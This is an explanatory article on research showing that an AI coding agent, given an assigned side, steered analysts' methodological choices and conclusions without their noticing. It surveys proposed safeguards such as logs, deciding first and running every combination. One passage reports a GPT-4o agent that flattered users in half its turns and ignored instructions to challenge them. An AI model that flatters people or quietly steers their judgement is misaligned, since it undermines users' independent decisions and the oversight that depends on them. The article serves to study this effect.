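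The analysts agreed with the coin 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have agreed with it about half the time. The table lists the options from Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), with the rates that the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Decision | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
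| Weighting | Every farm equally, or larger producers more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in both groups, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only those that joined the service, or all members | 81% |

### The four registered results

The researchers registered four questions about the effect of the agent's assigned view. Two of the answers were statistically significant and two were not.

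| Question | Effect of the agent's view | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Did it change the four analytical decisions? | +72 percentage points | < 0.001 |
| Did it change the final recommendation? | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Did it lead people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate? | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Did it make people abandon a side they had already taken? | +53 points | < 0.001 |

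The 72 points and the 86% are two measures of the same behaviour. Suppose the analyst would go whichever way the agent leaned in 72% of decisions, and would make the same choice regardless in the other 28%. The coin would match half of that 28% by chance, so total agreement would be 72% + 14% = 86%. The 95% confidence interval for the 72 points is 60 to 83, and even the low end is a very large effect.

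In their final recommendation, 54% of analysts supported extending the service when the agent favoured extension, and 36% did when the agent opposed it. With only 50 people, this result is compatible with anything from no effect to a shift of about 35 points, so it doesn't show that the analysts decided independently of the agent. They also had less left to decide by then, because an estimate was either above or below the board's threshold.

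The earlier choices had largely determined the recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips about method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The exact figure is uncertain because there were so few recommendations, but an agent that influences the choice of measure and method can influence the conclusion without arguing for it.

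The fourth result comes from 38 cases in which an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued against two of the plan's main choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

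### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts wrote down why they had picked one option over the other, without being able to look back at the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions correctly. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's.

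The 15% figure shows that a reader can't detect the agent's influence from an analyst's explanation, but it doesn't show that the analysts were unaware of that influence. The researchers asked for reasons, and someone who learns a good argument from a colleague will usually give the argument without mentioning the colleague. When asked directly, nearly half the analysts didn't rate the recommendation as mainly theirs.

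Reviewers' confidence was no better a guide to whether they had resisted the agent. Average self-rated confidence was 71 out of 100 among those who had followed the agent on all four decisions and 73 among those who had resisted at least once.

People also misjudge what influences their decisions when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed property listings with manipulated prices to students and to estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, while most of the estate agents said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

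### How far the trial can be generalised

The client was fictional and the data were synthetic, so bad advice would have harmed no one. An analyst with a reputation at stake, or with more than an hour, might push back more. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience of analysis. They all did the same task.

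The researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This hardly matters for the 72-point effect, because no choice of analysis could plausibly have produced an effect that large. It would matter more if the two borderline results had p-values just below 0.05.

The most important limitation is that the researchers told the agent to take sides. An ordinary agent might present both options more evenly, but it would still favour some options over others. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned views, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

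IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference. The trial had only 50 people and could easily have missed a moderate difference, so experience may still protect people somewhat.

### Persuasion or deference?

Either measure of productivity was reasonable, so an analyst who accepted a good argument for one of them did nothing wrong. Most research on over-reliance uses tasks with a correct answer, where accepting bad advice counts as relying too much and rejecting good advice counts as relying too little. Accepting the advice in this trial was not over-reliance in that sense, because none of the advice was bad.

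Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether analysts weighed the agent's arguments and found them convincing, or deferred to the agent, adopting its choice in place of their own judgement, perhaps without realising it. Analysts who repeated the agent's arguments could have done either. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which points towards deference. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and it stated its view first in 77% of decisions. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal mentioned.

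An experiment could separate persuasion from deference by varying the quality of the argument. Suppose an agent tells three groups of credit analysts to define the foundry's failure as bankruptcy, giving one group a strong reason, another a weak reason and the third no reason. Analysts who are open to persuasion would follow the strong argument much more often than the weak one, while deferential analysts would follow the agent about equally in all three groups. The researchers could also ask each analyst to make the best case for the rejected definition, or to define failure for a different company a month later, without the agent. An analyst who had been persuaded should make the same choice again and be able to explain when it would be wrong.

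The distinction matters less for oversight than it seems, though. Each analyst heard a full case for only one option, chosen by coin flip. If the coin had landed the other way, most of them would have defended the opposite choice, so they weren't an independent check on the agent even if they were sincerely convinced.

### Many analysts, one model

The problem grows when many analysts use the same model. Suppose that analysts without AI would split evenly on each of the four decisions. Two of them would make the same choice on all four only one time in 16, or about 6%. Now give both an agent with the same preferences, and let each analyst follow it 86% of the time. They would agree on any one decision with probability

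0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76,

and on all four with probability 0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33, if the decisions are independent. A client who saw the two reports would take their agreement as confirmation, though much of it came from the model. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in research on AI safety.

If the model's preferred choices are good, the shared answer could be better than most of the answers it replaced. But disagreement is useful to a reader. When 29 teams got different results from the same football data, the differences showed that the answer depended on the method. If all 29 had used one agent, the answer would have depended on the method just as much, but their matching results would have hidden this.

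Social science may be moving in this direction. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative researchers in February and March 2026. Only 20% used coding agents at least weekly, but of those, 86% used Claude Code and 31% used Codex, the next most common. The survey probably overstates Claude's share, because it recruited people for a study that offered them access to Claude. Use of coding agents was highest among doctoral students and postdocs, who have had less time to form their own methodological preferences.

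### Over-reliance when there is a right answer

Some of the evidence comes from tasks where an analyst can be clearly wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science thought aloud as they used the same agent on a test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less of the test.

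There were only 20 participants, and they decided for themselves how much to delegate, so the delegation may not have caused the invalid work. People who didn't understand the task had good reason to delegate it and were likely to get it wrong anyway. Even so, a manager who measured only how much each person finished would have favoured the people who produced invalid work.

Skilled people can also do worse with a tool. The Transmitter reports a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with it. The software wasn't a language model, and six readers is a very small group, but the result is a reason not to assume that skill protects analysts from doing worse with a tool.

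AI can reduce plain errors at the same time. In Anthropic's trial, another 11 analysts did the farming task without AI. Six of them made serious methodological or coding errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used it. The difference in error rates is too large to be chance, but according to 新智元 the 11 chose to work without AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the agent was responsible, an employer who banned it would get more independent choices but also more analyses with serious errors.

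Expertise may help more with errors than with judgement calls. Another Anthropic study, based on records of how people use Claude Code, found that experts in a subject succeed more often and recover more easily when something goes wrong. An expert can notice that a number is impossible, but when two options are both defensible, nothing looks wrong, and the expert has to remember to ask what the other option was. The same study found that people generally decide what to build while the agent decides how to build it. That split may suit software, but in the farming task the choice of method determined the answer.

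### Does the skill itself decline?

People who let an agent make these choices may eventually become worse at making them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents are hard to oversee and that extended use weakens the abilities needed to oversee them. They point out that developers and official guidance tell users to audit outputs and double-check for mistakes, but give them almost no way to do so. They want designers to support reviewers' critical judgement and employers to counteract the loss of skill. Their position paper cites research in several fields on automation and critical thinking, but reports no experiment of its own.

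Pfaff's worry that junior analysts will learn less from their mentors has some anecdotal support. Deseret News (2025) quotes a senior engineer at Anthropic who said junior colleagues come to them with questions less often. The engineer also acknowledged that AI can answer faster and better, which could speed up learning. Fewer questions to a mentor don't prove that anyone is less skilled.

A direct test would measure analysts' unaided work, assign half of them to use an agent for six months, and then measure everyone's unaided work again. Anthropic's trial gave people only an hour with an agent, so it can show whether they used their judgement during that hour but not whether longer use would erode it.

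### Labels, logs and training

Pfaff makes five recommendations for intelligence services:

1. Separate AI contributions from human ones in each product and describe the prompts.
2. Require dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques.
3. Use several models along with human judgement.
4. Train analysts in the limits of AI.
5. Keep audit logs and review cases where AI led to mistakes.

None of the five comes with a test, but the trial gives some idea of which might reduce deference.

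Labels that analysts write themselves look unreliable, because so few mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. A direct question such as "Who first proposed this measure?" might get better answers, but a log of the conversations would be more dependable. Herdağdelen and colleagues needed the full conversations to trace the repeated arguments. Logs can therefore reveal an agent's influence, but the trial didn't test whether keeping or reading them reduces that influence.

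A useful log would record, for each important choice, who raised it first, which alternatives came up and which of them the analyst examined. A review that starts from mistakes, as Pfaff proposes, would miss most of what happened in the trial. For example, the foundry report might define failure as bankruptcy because the agent suggested it, and no reviewer would call that an error.

Training in AI's limits usually covers hallucination, bias and overconfidence. That should help an analyst catch an invented court filing. It seems less likely to help against an honest argument for a reasonable option, which is what the agent offered in the trial.

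The evidence on structured techniques isn't encouraging either. In the British test, the analysis of competing hypotheses barely improved the analysts' answers. That experiment involved no AI, so it doesn't show whether such a technique would make an analyst rely less on an agent's first suggestion.

### Deciding first

An analyst can write down a choice before asking the agent. The trial didn't assign anyone to do this, but the 38 cases in which analysts had already taken a side give a rough idea of how much it helps. Analysts kept their choice 94% of the time when the agent agreed and 40% of the time when it disagreed. The agent's view still moved the outcome by more than 50 percentage points, compared with 72 across all decisions. Analysts who state a view early may be more confident to begin with, so deciding first may not explain even this modest difference.

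Writing the choice down also lets the director see changes that a signature on the finished report would not show. If the analyst first defined failure as a month without deliveries, then changed it to bankruptcy after talking to the agent, the director can ask why.

The order also matters at human gates such as HLER's second, where a person judges a causal design that the model has already proposed. Anthropic's trial suggests that many people would approve that design and could equally have approved the alternative. Asking reviewers for their own design first might help, although it would take much more of their time.

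### Asking for the other side

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the strongest argument for every option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner recommends putting this in the file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads, so that the agent must state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. This is easy to do and addresses the one-sidedness found in the trial, but the trial included no two-sided agent for comparison.

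An agent may also ignore such an instruction. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Harari, 2026) examined 17,930 turns of conversation from two studies in which a GPT-4o agent helped people reflect on their careers. The agent kept to rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. It was also told not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half its turns and almost never challenged them. A user who sees no challenge can't tell whether the agent looked for objections and found none or didn't look.

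GPT-4o is an old model, and the agent in Anthropic's trial argued well for whichever side it was given. A current agent would probably argue the other side too if the user specifically asked. The request "For each choice, name one alternative and give the best argument for it" is easier to check than "Challenge my assumptions", because the user can see when an alternative is missing.

Asking for the user's view first may have a drawback. In the career studies, people who used the agent ended up more doubtful and less committed to their plans than people who completed the same programme as a written survey. The survey presented each decision once, while the agent asked again when someone hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up most doubtful. Some doubt might help an overconfident analyst, but repeated questions might only delay one who has a deadline.

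### Several models, or every combination

Running a second model can reveal a choice that the first one made without saying so. In Gao and Xiao's trading experiment, a user who ran both Opus and Sonnet would probably have learned that market efficiency can be measured in more than one way. But two models can share a preference, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. When they disagree, the analyst still has to choose, and may simply pick the more persuasive answer. This remedy for deference is also untested.

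When there are only a few choices to make, an agent could run every combination. The farming task had four decisions with two options each, so there were 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Running all 16 would take an agent little more effort than running one, and its report could then include how many of them put the gain above the board's threshold. If all 16 do, it hardly matters who chose the measure. If nine do, the board knows that the answer depends on what it means by productivity, and it can decide that itself.

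Gao and Xiao's system already does something like this for published studies. The method would still require judgement, since someone has to decide which options belong on the list, and an agent that drew up the list could leave out the one that mattered. It also works only where software can carry out each option, so an agent couldn't use it to recalculate the foundry's prospects as if the analyst had phoned the bank.
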